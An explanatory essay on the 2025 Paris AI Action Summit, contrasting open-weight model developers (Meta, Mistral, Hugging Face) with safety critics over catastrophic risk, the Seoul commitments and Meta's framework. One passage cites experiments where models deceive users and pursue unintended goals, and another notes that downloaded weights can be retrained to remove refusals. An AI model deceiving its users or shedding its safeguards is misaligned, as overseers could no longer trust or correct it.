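# Open-model developers and frontier-safety critics on the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

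## The Paris summit and its emphasis on open models

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it. It was the third summit in a series that the British government had begun in 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The French hosts shifted the focus to investment, adoption and access, which took up most of the programme. The closing statement included a phrase in favour of "open AI models", which are, roughly, models that people outside the developer's company can download and use themselves. Companies that release such models welcomed the change, but many AI safety researchers considered the summit a failure.

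These reactions are partly two sides of one argument, because some safety researchers think releasing powerful models is dangerous. But a safety researcher could also object to the Paris summit for other reasons, and understanding the dispute over open models requires separating those reasons from objections to releasing the models.

### What "open" means for an AI model

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer has the model predict text or solve tasks, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt until the results are good. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also train it further on their own data to change how it behaves, including by undoing the developer's training that makes it refuse certain requests.

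OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. The developer cannot recall the weights once they have been downloaded.

In ordinary software, a program is open source if anyone may read, change and share the source code that programmers wrote. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, because they are produced by running training code on a great deal of data. In the strict sense, then, open-source AI requires the developer to release the code and information about the training data along with the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024, but it settled little. As OpenUK described in *AI Action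 Summit* (2025), critics disliked its treatment of data disclosure and feared that it would undermine the older software definition. The Free Software Foundation was drafting its own statement, and a new group, the Open Source Alliance, launched an "Open Weights Definition" at the summit. Others grade each model's code, weights and data separately instead of using a single label.

R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why the distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, with its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the material with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also described its methods in detail, but it did not release the training data or the full training code, so outsiders could not rebuild R1 from scratch or inspect the data it had learned from.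 R1 is therefore open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. Hugging Face, a company that runs the main public repository of AI models, began work almost immediately on a fully open version. Speakers in Paris often said "open source" where "open-weight" would have been accurate.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, was about catastrophic risk, meaning very large harms such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, or the loss of human control over AI systems. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS, the hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries. At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, AI companies made voluntary promises, including one to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit. A safety framework sets out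 which dangerous capabilities would lead a company to add safeguards or withhold a model.

France then invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. That many participants made agreement harder to reach, but suited a government looking for investors. CSIS interpreted the change from "safety" to "action" in the summit's name as a shift towards adoption. Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* that, according to OpenAI executives, government leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. OpenUK, which promotes open technology and so has an interest in the claim, repeats a story that people at Bletchley said "open source" exactly twice. Speakers in Paris used the term from the opening remarks onward.

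In *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), senior fellow Rob Reich attributed the change to a combination of French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek.

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the speech that closed the first day, Macron (2025) announced €109 billion of private investment in France, declared "we are back in the race", and promised simpler rules and quick permits for data centres running on nuclear electricity. He also urged European companies to buy European, and mentioned a deal that the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën had just made with Mistral, a Paris developer known for its open-weight models. The speech did not mention open models as such, but they fitted the plan. A country whose AI companies are much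 smaller than OpenAI gains from models that its firms can adapt and run without renting them from an American competitor. According to OpenUK, an index published in September 2024 ranked France first in Europe for open-source AI.

The open-source movement had been gaining ground for some years. According to figures OpenUK cites from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, a third of new language models were open source in 2021, 44.4% in 2022 and two thirds in 2023. Most of those were not among the best models, but DeepSeek's R1 performed close to the level of the leading American systems. Its training reportedly cost about $5 million, when such a model had been thought to need $100 million. That figure is somewhat doubtful, but investors believed it enough that the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell almost 20% in a day. Ten days after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief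 executive, conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

DeepSeek is probably the easiest of Reich's three currents to overrate, because France had settled on the summit's name and theme months before R1 appeared. R1 gave speakers a fresh example of an openly downloadable model near the frontier, from a company few people outside the field had heard of. Reich did not welcome the result, and thought leaders who dismissed safety for the sake of speed showed "a dangerous myopia".

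### The Paris statement

Governments closed the AI Action Summit (2025) with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). It is about two pages long, applies only to civil uses of AI, and is not binding. Its reference to open models is in the first paragraph, where the signatories base their actions on science, solutions and policy standards, with the solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

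The signatories did not define "open", so the phrase covers both R1 and models with published data and code. They also promised no exemption from regulation and no protection for developers who release weights, and the words about countries' frameworks leave each government free to restrict release by law. The phrase predates the summit and appears word for word in a draft that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated to delegations on 7 February.

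Six priorities follow:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- conditions in which innovation can thrive, without concentration of the market;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- sustainability for people and the planet;
- closer international cooperation on governance.

Openness thus appears twice, and the priority on market concentration resembles an argument that open-model developers often make. The signatories set out concrete steps for some of the priorities. They announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, model development, openness and audits, among other things. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and proposed a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs.

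The statement gave safety no such treatment. "Safe" and "secure" are two of seven adjectives in the second priority, and in a later paragraph the signatories acknowledged that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". There they also commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made at them, and undertook to keep addressing risks to information integrity, such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological attacks, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they set no deadlines and assigned no tasks related to these risks. The closest they came was to renew a commitment to a scientific panel and a "Global Dialogue" on AI under the United Nations. Either could take up catastrophic risk, but both came from an earlier UN agreement, and the statement does not direct them to do so.

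### Who signed, and who did not

The official text lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India, Japan, Canada and Brazil, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while a press copy of the AI Action Summit's statement (2025), which the Élysée issued on 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. That copy lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds organisations that the official list leaves out, such as UNESCO, the OECD and Hugging Face. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée said that day more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so Cambodia probably signed after the press copy was issued.

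Of the countries that did not sign the declaration, the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, and the United States made the news. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions" of national security. In July 2025 a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Both the spokesperson and the minister said Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

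Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the explanation, telling the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement for the government to disagree with. UKAI, a trade association for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with the United States. Downing Street denied that it had followed the American lead. Its stated reason is at least consistent with the government's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

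The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral institutions and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that American officials did not express a general rejection of global AI governance in Paris, so the decision should not be read as one. The sharper break came later in 2025, at the UN Security Council. None of the reasons that either government gave, or that others reported, concerned open models.

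### The leaders' speeches

The American vice president made the summit's best-known attack on safety policy, but the warmest official praise for open source came from elsewhere. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He argued that building power plants and chip factories would win the future of AI, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Near the end, he conceded that this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a remark Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

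Vance did not mention open-source or open-weight models, and his references to "openness" concerned partnership between countries and the regulatory climate in the United States. But one of his arguments does bear on open models. He said that the companies asking for safety regulation are very often established in the market, and suggested that governments should ask whom such rules would benefit. Reich replied that DeepSeek's success disproved the idea that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism. DeepSeek's success does not settle the matter, because if a newcomer can catch up cheaply, the established companies have less of a lead to protect but also a better reason to want rules that would slow the newcomer down. Neither possibility shows whether a given safety concern is correct.

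Modi explicitly supported open source in his address, published on the prime minister's official site, PMIndia. He called on countries to "develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency" as part of an appeal to share computing power, talent and data with poorer countries. China, which also signed the statement, makes a similar case. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports China's argument that accessible models will spread the benefits of AI around the world.

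In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, European Commission President von der Leyen (2025) counted open source among the distinguishing features of European AI because it can spread much faster. She mentioned it "along with proprietary systems" and did not suggest that one should replace the other. She also kept to the older vocabulary of safety more firmly than any other leader. She introduced the meeting as the third summit on AI safety and defended the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, while promising in the same passage to cut red tape.

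## What Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta supported, and their arguments

In February 2025, people from Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta all argued for open models or signed documents that did, but their praise for the summit itself is much harder to find. Meta's policy chief spent two weeks attacking European rules, Mistral's chief executive talked about adoption and customers, and the head of Hugging Face signed a letter. The long written tributes to the summit came from Mozilla and OpenUK, which promote open technology but do not build frontier models.

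### Meta

Meta develops Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the summit on 10 February that "governments should support open source AI", according to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*. This was a request about policy and doesn't show what he thought of the summit itself.

At an anniversary celebration for Meta's Paris research laboratory at about the same time, LeCun told guests that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon is wrong, that generative models cannot build up knowledge of the world by prediction, and that nobody can yet make a robot as smart as a cat. These views fit his position on release, since someone who holds them has little reason to fear that a downloaded model will escape human control. They are less reassuring about biological or cyber attacks, where a person who intends harm needs only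 a useful model. LeCun also did not set Meta's strategy. In November, Olson (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that he was leaving the company, which was scrambling to match OpenAI's chatbots.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had a narrower target, the Code of Practice that independent experts were drafting for the European Union to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The draft covered transparency, copyright and how developers should assess and reduce large-scale risks. Kroet, in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, reported that Kaplan called the draft's additional rules "unworkable" at an event Meta hosted in Brussels on 4 February, and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. Kaplan also argued that openness would help Europe compete, and that China would be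 the only winner if Europe and the United States failed to work together. Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, also reports Kaplan's complaint that the code raised "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". In its own summary, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation*, Meta argued that Europe should drop its "overbearing" approach to regulation so that it can benefit from open-source AI.

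Kaplan made the same case at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, five days after the summit closed. According to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*, he spoke about the social and economic value of open-source AI and the importance of western nations winning the AI race. The press focused instead on his threat that Meta would raise discriminatory enforcement with President Trump, which Hetzner (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg's new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*. The EU had by then fined Meta more than $3 billion under privacy and antitrust law, which has little to do with open models. In July Meta refused to sign the finished code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan used openness as a reason for Europe to regulate American companies less, and he gave no opinion of the Paris summit in the remarks these outlets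 reported.

### Mistral

In an interview on the summit stage, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Ina Fried of Axios that Europeans and the rest of the world needed "to actually adopt the technology faster", Axios reported. He also told the summit how Mistral had changed from a science company making strong models for laptops into one that builds custom applications for businesses, according to Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Both remarks are about using and selling AI, not about why developers should release model weights.

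Macron did more to promote Mistral than Mensch did. In a television interview he told viewers to "go and download Le Chat", Mistral's chatbot, rather than ChatGPT. The app had reached phones only the week before. TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT competitor Le Chat surpasses 1m downloads* (2025) reported that it passed a million downloads within two weeks of its launch and became the most downloaded free iPhone app in France. But Le Chat ran on Mistral's servers, much as ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's, so Macron was promoting a French product more than an open one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI told the broadcaster RFI that France had already wanted to protect "this French nugget" during the earlier negotiations over the AI Act.

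Mensch had been much more direct about release in a May 2024 interview with TIME, saying "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models". He wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use general-purpose models, not the models themselves. Few defenders of open models need to claim there is no risk, since their case only requires that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Hugging Face and the letter for Current AI

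Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and Mensch signed an open letter just before the summit. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the ten initial signatories called on governments, companies and civil society to create "new global public goods in AI", chiefly valuable public data sets with privacy protections, apparently including medical or biological data. They also asked for incentives to develop smaller open models that do less harm to the environment, for research on AI's effects in schools and healthcare, and for open-source AI to become more transparent, safe and accessible. A researcher who opposes releasing the weights of the most capable models could accept nearly all of this.

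The letter supported Current AI, a foundation for "public interest AI" that began work on 11 February. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) put the initial investment at $400 million, from the French and other governments, philanthropies and companies. OpenUK reports a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The foundation planned to widen access to data, fund open tools and standards, and develop ways of auditing AI systems. Hugging Face is listed as a supporting organisation, while Mistral appears only through Mensch, one of eleven individual "champions". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI board member, was another champion, so supporting Current AI did not commit anyone to releasing frontier models.

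Hugging Face's own post about the summit, *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), was about energy use. In the post, published on 11 February, the company and its partners ranked 166 models by the energy they use on ten common tasks, and introduced ratings of one to five stars like those on household appliances. Developers of closed models could take part too. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025) names Meta among the collaborators. Fortune (2025) reports that Thomas Wolf, another co-founder of Hugging Face, said "One limit is ambition" on 11 February at Station F, a start-up centre in Paris, where speakers were urging founders to build their companies in Europe.

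Delangue's documented contribution that week was a signature. Hugging Face is also listed on the Élysée's press copy of the Paris statement, which includes a phrase in favour of open models. A month later, Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) made a fuller case, arguing that open systems and open science make AI more efficient, more reliably adopted and more secure.

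### Mozilla and OpenUK

Mitchell Baker, the chairwoman of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was far more enthusiastic about the summit, which she had helped to plan as a member of its steering committee. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* she called it "one of the most positive and proactive international gatherings on AI so far". She wrote that the discussion at Bletchley Park had treated open-source AI as a risk, whereas people in Paris increasingly recognised that openness was "essential" to safety. Her evidence included the speeches by von der Leyen and Modi, Current AI, and Macron's €109 billion of investment, although data centres built with that money could run closed models as easily as open ones.

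Linda Griffin, who runs Mozilla's global affairs, was more guarded. She supported open models but, unlike Kaplan, did not want fewer rules. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, she judged that the summit had succeeded in changing the conversation about open source. But she said that "open for open's sake is bad", that open source needs guardrails, and that the leaders' talk against regulation worried her.

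OpenUK praised the change that most upset safety researchers, describing "a decisive shift from safety to solutions, from rules to tools". The full version of its review, the *AI Openness Report* (2025), called the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, "somewhat out of kilter". It granted that Bengio's report examined open weights at length and acknowledged the importance of open source.

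### What the companies gain from openness

All three companies have a commercial interest in open models. Openness helps Meta gain users for Llama. According to Fortune (2024), a Meta executive named Paluri argued in December 2024 that Llama owed its success largely to being accessible, since a model needs distribution as well as talent, computing power and data. Mistral sells licences and access to proprietary models alongside its open ones, and the free models can attract customers for its paid products. Hugging Face runs what Hugging Face (2025) describes as the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems, so it benefits when developers have more to share. An employee interviewed in Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* said that the company had recently become profitable and was worth $4.5 billion.

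These interests help explain why the companies favour openness, but they do not show that the arguments are wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have an equally obvious interest in selling access to closed models.

### Shared work and faster progress

The simplest argument for open models is that research advances faster when people share it. At the anniversary celebration, LeCun complained about an "inappropriate superiority complex" in some Silicon Valley circles, where he said people assume they have a monopoly on good ideas and suspect fraud when somebody else has one. If good ideas can come from anywhere, a laboratory that keeps its methods secret loses the help of most of the people who might improve them. Nyalleng Moorosi, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Computer Weekly that progress often happens when many people can tinker, and that African developers have to find different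 approaches because they have less money and computing power.

DeepSeek's R1 was the natural example in February 2025. According to OpenUK, DeepSeek cut its costs by distilling existing open models, which means training a new model on the outputs of older ones, and Hugging Face was soon building on R1. This is good evidence that openness helps others catch up, but weaker evidence that it advances the frontier, because some of the American systems that R1 had nearly matched were closed. Meta's side sometimes claimed much more. Fortune quotes the view that progress in the coming decades "will only happen if we go the open route", which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had already achieved with closed models.

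A safety critic can accept the modest version of this argument and still oppose release, because if sharing speeds up useful work, it probably also speeds up harmful work and leaves less time to prepare for it.

### Control by a few companies

Most of the people Computer Weekly interviewed about the summit saw market concentration as the defining issue in AI. Open weights make users less dependent on a model's supplier, who can raise the price of a closed model, change it or withdraw it. A hospital with the weights on its own computers, for example, can keep using the same model whatever the supplier does.

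Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) gives an example from content moderation. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned posts for abuse and spam for other companies, and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord, a chat service that had used Smyte, had to build its own system. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, feared something similar for whole countries, with governments paying "extortionate rents" to a few technology companies for a generation. Griffin, citing Current AI's founder Martin Tisné, said that countries other than the United States and China could not take part in AI without open systems.

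Andrew Strait, Marcus's colleague at the institute, replied that established companies can exploit open projects too. He said large firms had used open-source communities for free labour, then used the results to build closed products that customers came to depend on. Publishing a project openly does not prevent this, because the biggest companies have as much right to use it as anyone. Strait did not oppose openness, and thought it could make competition fairer by giving other organisations what private companies already have.

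Licences can also limit the effect. The Open Source Initiative (2025) objected in a letter about European policy that May that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate a special licence with Meta, so the model was "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them". R1's licence had no such condition.

Model weights also need hardware to run. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted less dependence on a handful of cloud providers and chip makers, and Moorosi warned that even "public AI" might run on rented private servers under contracts that leave the ownership of public data unclear. Google is one of Current AI's core partners, and Strait expected the foundation to face conflicting pressure from its funders. Even if open models were used everywhere, the chip market could remain as concentrated as before. The argument about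 control is therefore strongest where the dependence is on a model's developer and the licence is permissive.

### Outside scrutiny and safety

Baker drew on an old idea from computer security when she called openness essential to safety. According to Platformer, adopting open-source security tools such as Snort, which detects network intruders, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit, seemed unwise at first because attackers could also read the code. But with many people examining it, programmers found and fixed flaws sooner, and more companies used the tools because they cost little. Wachter applied the same reasoning to AI, telling Computer Weekly that openness makes auditing easier and that the existence of some risk does not mean it outweighs the benefits. Griffin thought the public would never trust models when "no one understands what's going into them".

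The comparison works well for finding problems but less well for fixing them. Outsiders who have the weights can measure a model's biases, look for security holes and check the developer's claims, though the weights alone do not show what went into the model. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, the people it endangers install the corrected version. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has no reason to install a safer version and can keep using the old one.

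Some of what supporters called AI safety in Paris was also a different subject, online safety. Mozilla and OpenUK both cited ROOST, a non-profit organisation launched at the summit on 10 February, as progress on AI safety. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) expands the name as Robust Open Online Safety Tools. OpenUK gives it as "Robust Open Source Safety Tools", omitting "Online". Some of the tools help websites detect, review and report child sexual abuse material. Platformer describes others that make reviewing posts less distressing for human moderators or recognise abusive content, including a model from the games company Roblox that detects racism and sexual content in audio clips. ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years.

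Such tools address serious harms that are already happening, but they would not keep an autonomous system under human control or stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Nor do they strengthen the case for open weights, since ROOST's founding partners include OpenAI and Google, which could support open moderation software while keeping their leading models closed. Platformer remarked on Meta's absence. OpenUK counts LeCun among the backers and attaches the slogan "tools not rules" to the project, but the tools cannot replace rules on catastrophic risk because they were never meant to address it.

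### Whom safety rules protect

Some supporters of open models suspected that the safety case against them served the leading companies. Griffin said those companies have proprietary systems and have been "very good at briefing against" open source and making policymakers worry. Wachter likewise advised looking at who argues against open source and what they stand to gain. Vance had made a more general version of this argument in his speech, and Kaplan's complaint about hurdles for open-source models was similar.

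Reich had answered Vance with the example of DeepSeek. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, instead disputed the account of who wants regulation. His *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* says that the largest technology companies generally oppose it and lobby hard against it. Meta, for example, was then the sixth most valuable company in the world by Hetzner's ranking. Within a fortnight, its chief lobbyist, Kaplan, rejected a code on AI risk and threatened to involve the American president in disputes with Brussels. Stieffatre reports that eight digital industry groups had complained about the same code in January. It would be odd for so many large companies to fight safety rules if the rules were mainly meant to protect them.

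Wildeford's reply answers the claim about motives better than the claim about effects. A rule can hurt small companies most even if every large company opposed it, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Some rules would also burden open models more, whatever the size of the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can do neither with copies on other people's computers. Kaplan may have had such rules in mind, although he named none in the remarks that the press quoted. Whether they would be unfair depends on how much danger releasing weights adds, which cannot be judged from the motives of the companies on either side.

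## What the safety critics objected to

Most of the safety researchers who criticised the Paris summit did not mention open models. At least twelve people complained that governments had stopped discussing catastrophic risk. Five of them also complained that the summit had dropped the promises made in Seoul the year before. Only two, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also objected to openness itself. These counts cover public remarks from around the time of the summit, and others may have raised the same points elsewhere.

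### Silence about catastrophic risk

The criticism began before the leaders arrived, when the AI newsletter Transformer published a draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it about technical research or government testing of AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the failure to address catastrophic risks as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

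The draft already endorsed "open AI models", and none of the experts whom Transformer quoted objected to that. They complained about something else, though the article may have left out some of their remarks. Nick Moës, who runs the think tank The Future Society, even called the proposed public-interest AI platform "promising", although openness was one of its stated purposes. He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

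Before the summit, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, called France "a wonderful champion of international collaboration", The News International reported. His institute later urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* reports that Tegmark said the text ignored security threats and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. He was at best half right about their reasons, since Britain gave a reason of this kind but the United States did not.

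Bengio wrote on X that the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, Axios reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, collected angrier reactions and added his own. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked readers to imagine that the 2015 Paris climate conference had become an "Energy Action Summit", raised millions for fossil fuels and produced an agreement that did not mention climate change. Another commentator, Daniel Eth, argued that the United States should refuse to sign a text that left out biological weapons and loss of control. Wildeford was glad that the United States did refuse, and pointed out that France had signed a warning at Bletchley Park about misuse and loss of control.

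Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more polite. In a statement Anthropic published, he thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems would possibly amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, partly through outside evaluators.

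Amodei has a commercial interest here. Anthropic sells access to closed models and had published a safety plan in 2023, so rules like these would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing. But he did not mention open weights in the statement. Bengio, a university professor with no model to sell, made much the same complaint about neglected risk.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's AI envoy and the summit's chief organiser, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", Transformer reported. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, describes banners in the Grand Palais with the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Amodei, by contrast, cited experiments in which Anthropic's researchers found that models can deceive users and pursue goals in unintended ways. These experiments are hard to reconcile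 with "no evidence", although they show how a model behaves in a test and leave much doubt about whether it could ever escape human control.

### What happened to the International AI Safety Report

The organisers' treatment of the International AI Safety Report angered critics almost as much as the statement did. About 100 experts led by Bengio had written it, with the support of some 30 countries, including France. The 298-page report covers what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley Park to give later summits a shared set of facts.

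Bello (2025), who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summits, wrote on 31 January that she expected the report to be presented in Paris. Bengio presented it at the École normale supérieure on the Thursday before the leaders met. According to The Sun (Malaysia), he warned that "proof is steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. But the main programme had little space for the report, so the scientists, though free to speak, spoke mostly to people who had chosen to come and hear them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote for RUSI that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to a back room, and in a social media post he spoke of "a little hotel room offsite". CSIS describes Bengio as omnipresent at the summit's roughly 100 side events.

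The French may not deserve all the blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that American officials had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the United Nations, so if the Americans made those demands, the hosts gave way only on existential risk. This explanation doesn't involve open models.

### The promises made in Seoul

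In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider unacceptable and explain how they would stay below it. Governments also promised to identify the capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous, and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris. Transformer found no such thresholds in the draft statement and no plan for developing them.

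Many of the companies published their frameworks in time. Campos and Touzet complained that the official programme had no place for the frameworks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participants hastily organised the presentations themselves in hotels around the city. CSIS added that companies that had kept their promise used the summit stage to show off new products instead. Mowshowitz also objected that the statement ignored earlier commitments.

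Wildeford thought the frameworks still mostly lacked detail. In his view, companies needed clearer thresholds for danger, better ways to notice when a model had crossed one, and a plan for what to do then. He expected them to invest in these only if governments kept up the pressure, which governments did not do in Paris.

This complaint matters for open release because safety frameworks were the agreed way to decide when to withhold a model. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to decide correctly before it publishes them. People who worry about open weights therefore have a particular reason to want someone to check the frameworks.

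The Seoul commitments were compatible with open models. Meta and Mistral both signed them, and they allowed a developer to release the weights of any model whose risks it judged acceptable. A supporter of open models could equally have complained about the missing follow-up. DeepSeek is not among the sixteen companies on the UK government's list, and Mowshowitz noted that it had published no framework.

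### Meta's framework and Mistral's missing one

A week before the summit, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little expertise, or a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. For each outcome, it describes "threat scenarios", the steps by which someone might bring it about, and tests how much help, or "uplift", a model would give with them. A later, undated version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised the responses.

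| Risk level | Test in the 2025 version | Response in 2025 | Response in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Deploy |

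Meta wrote in the 2025 version that it intended to keep releasing models openly, in line with these rules, which made an exception for dangerous models. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the exception "a refreshing concession" after Meta's long publicity campaign for open-source AI, but pointed out that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set such thresholds. Wildeford applauded Meta for publishing the document, while Mowshowitz said it "reeks with disdain for the whole process".

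It is hard to tell how much the exception would restrain Meta. Meta gave no numerical threshold for significant uplift, because it considered the science of evaluation too weak to support one, and it left the final judgement to senior staff. It measures uplift against what people can already do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so as other companies' models improve, the same Meta model provides less uplift and becomes easier to release. Some of the safeguards Meta listed, such as filters against misuse, also offer little protection for a model with open weights.

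The Center for AI Policy objected instead that Meta considered only misuse and left out the dangers of AI agents acting on their own. Meta added loss of control in the later version. The new responses are closer to "stop" and "do not release" than they look, because even in 2025 Meta allowed itself to proceed once it had found adequate safeguards. Meta also dropped the sentence about intending to keep releasing models openly, though it kept open release as an option. It promised to publish a risk report with each frontier release, closed or open. It gave a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that would require an update, in effect admitting that publishing the weights can change a model's risk.

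Mistral had signed in Seoul too, but it had not published a framework when the summit opened. Wildeford called the framework "nowhere to be seen" and was more worried that nobody seemed to care. Transformer pointed out that Cédric O, one of Mistral's co-founders, had been France's digital minister, and critics suspected that the hosts were favouring a national champion. That connection does not show that Mistral influenced the programme.

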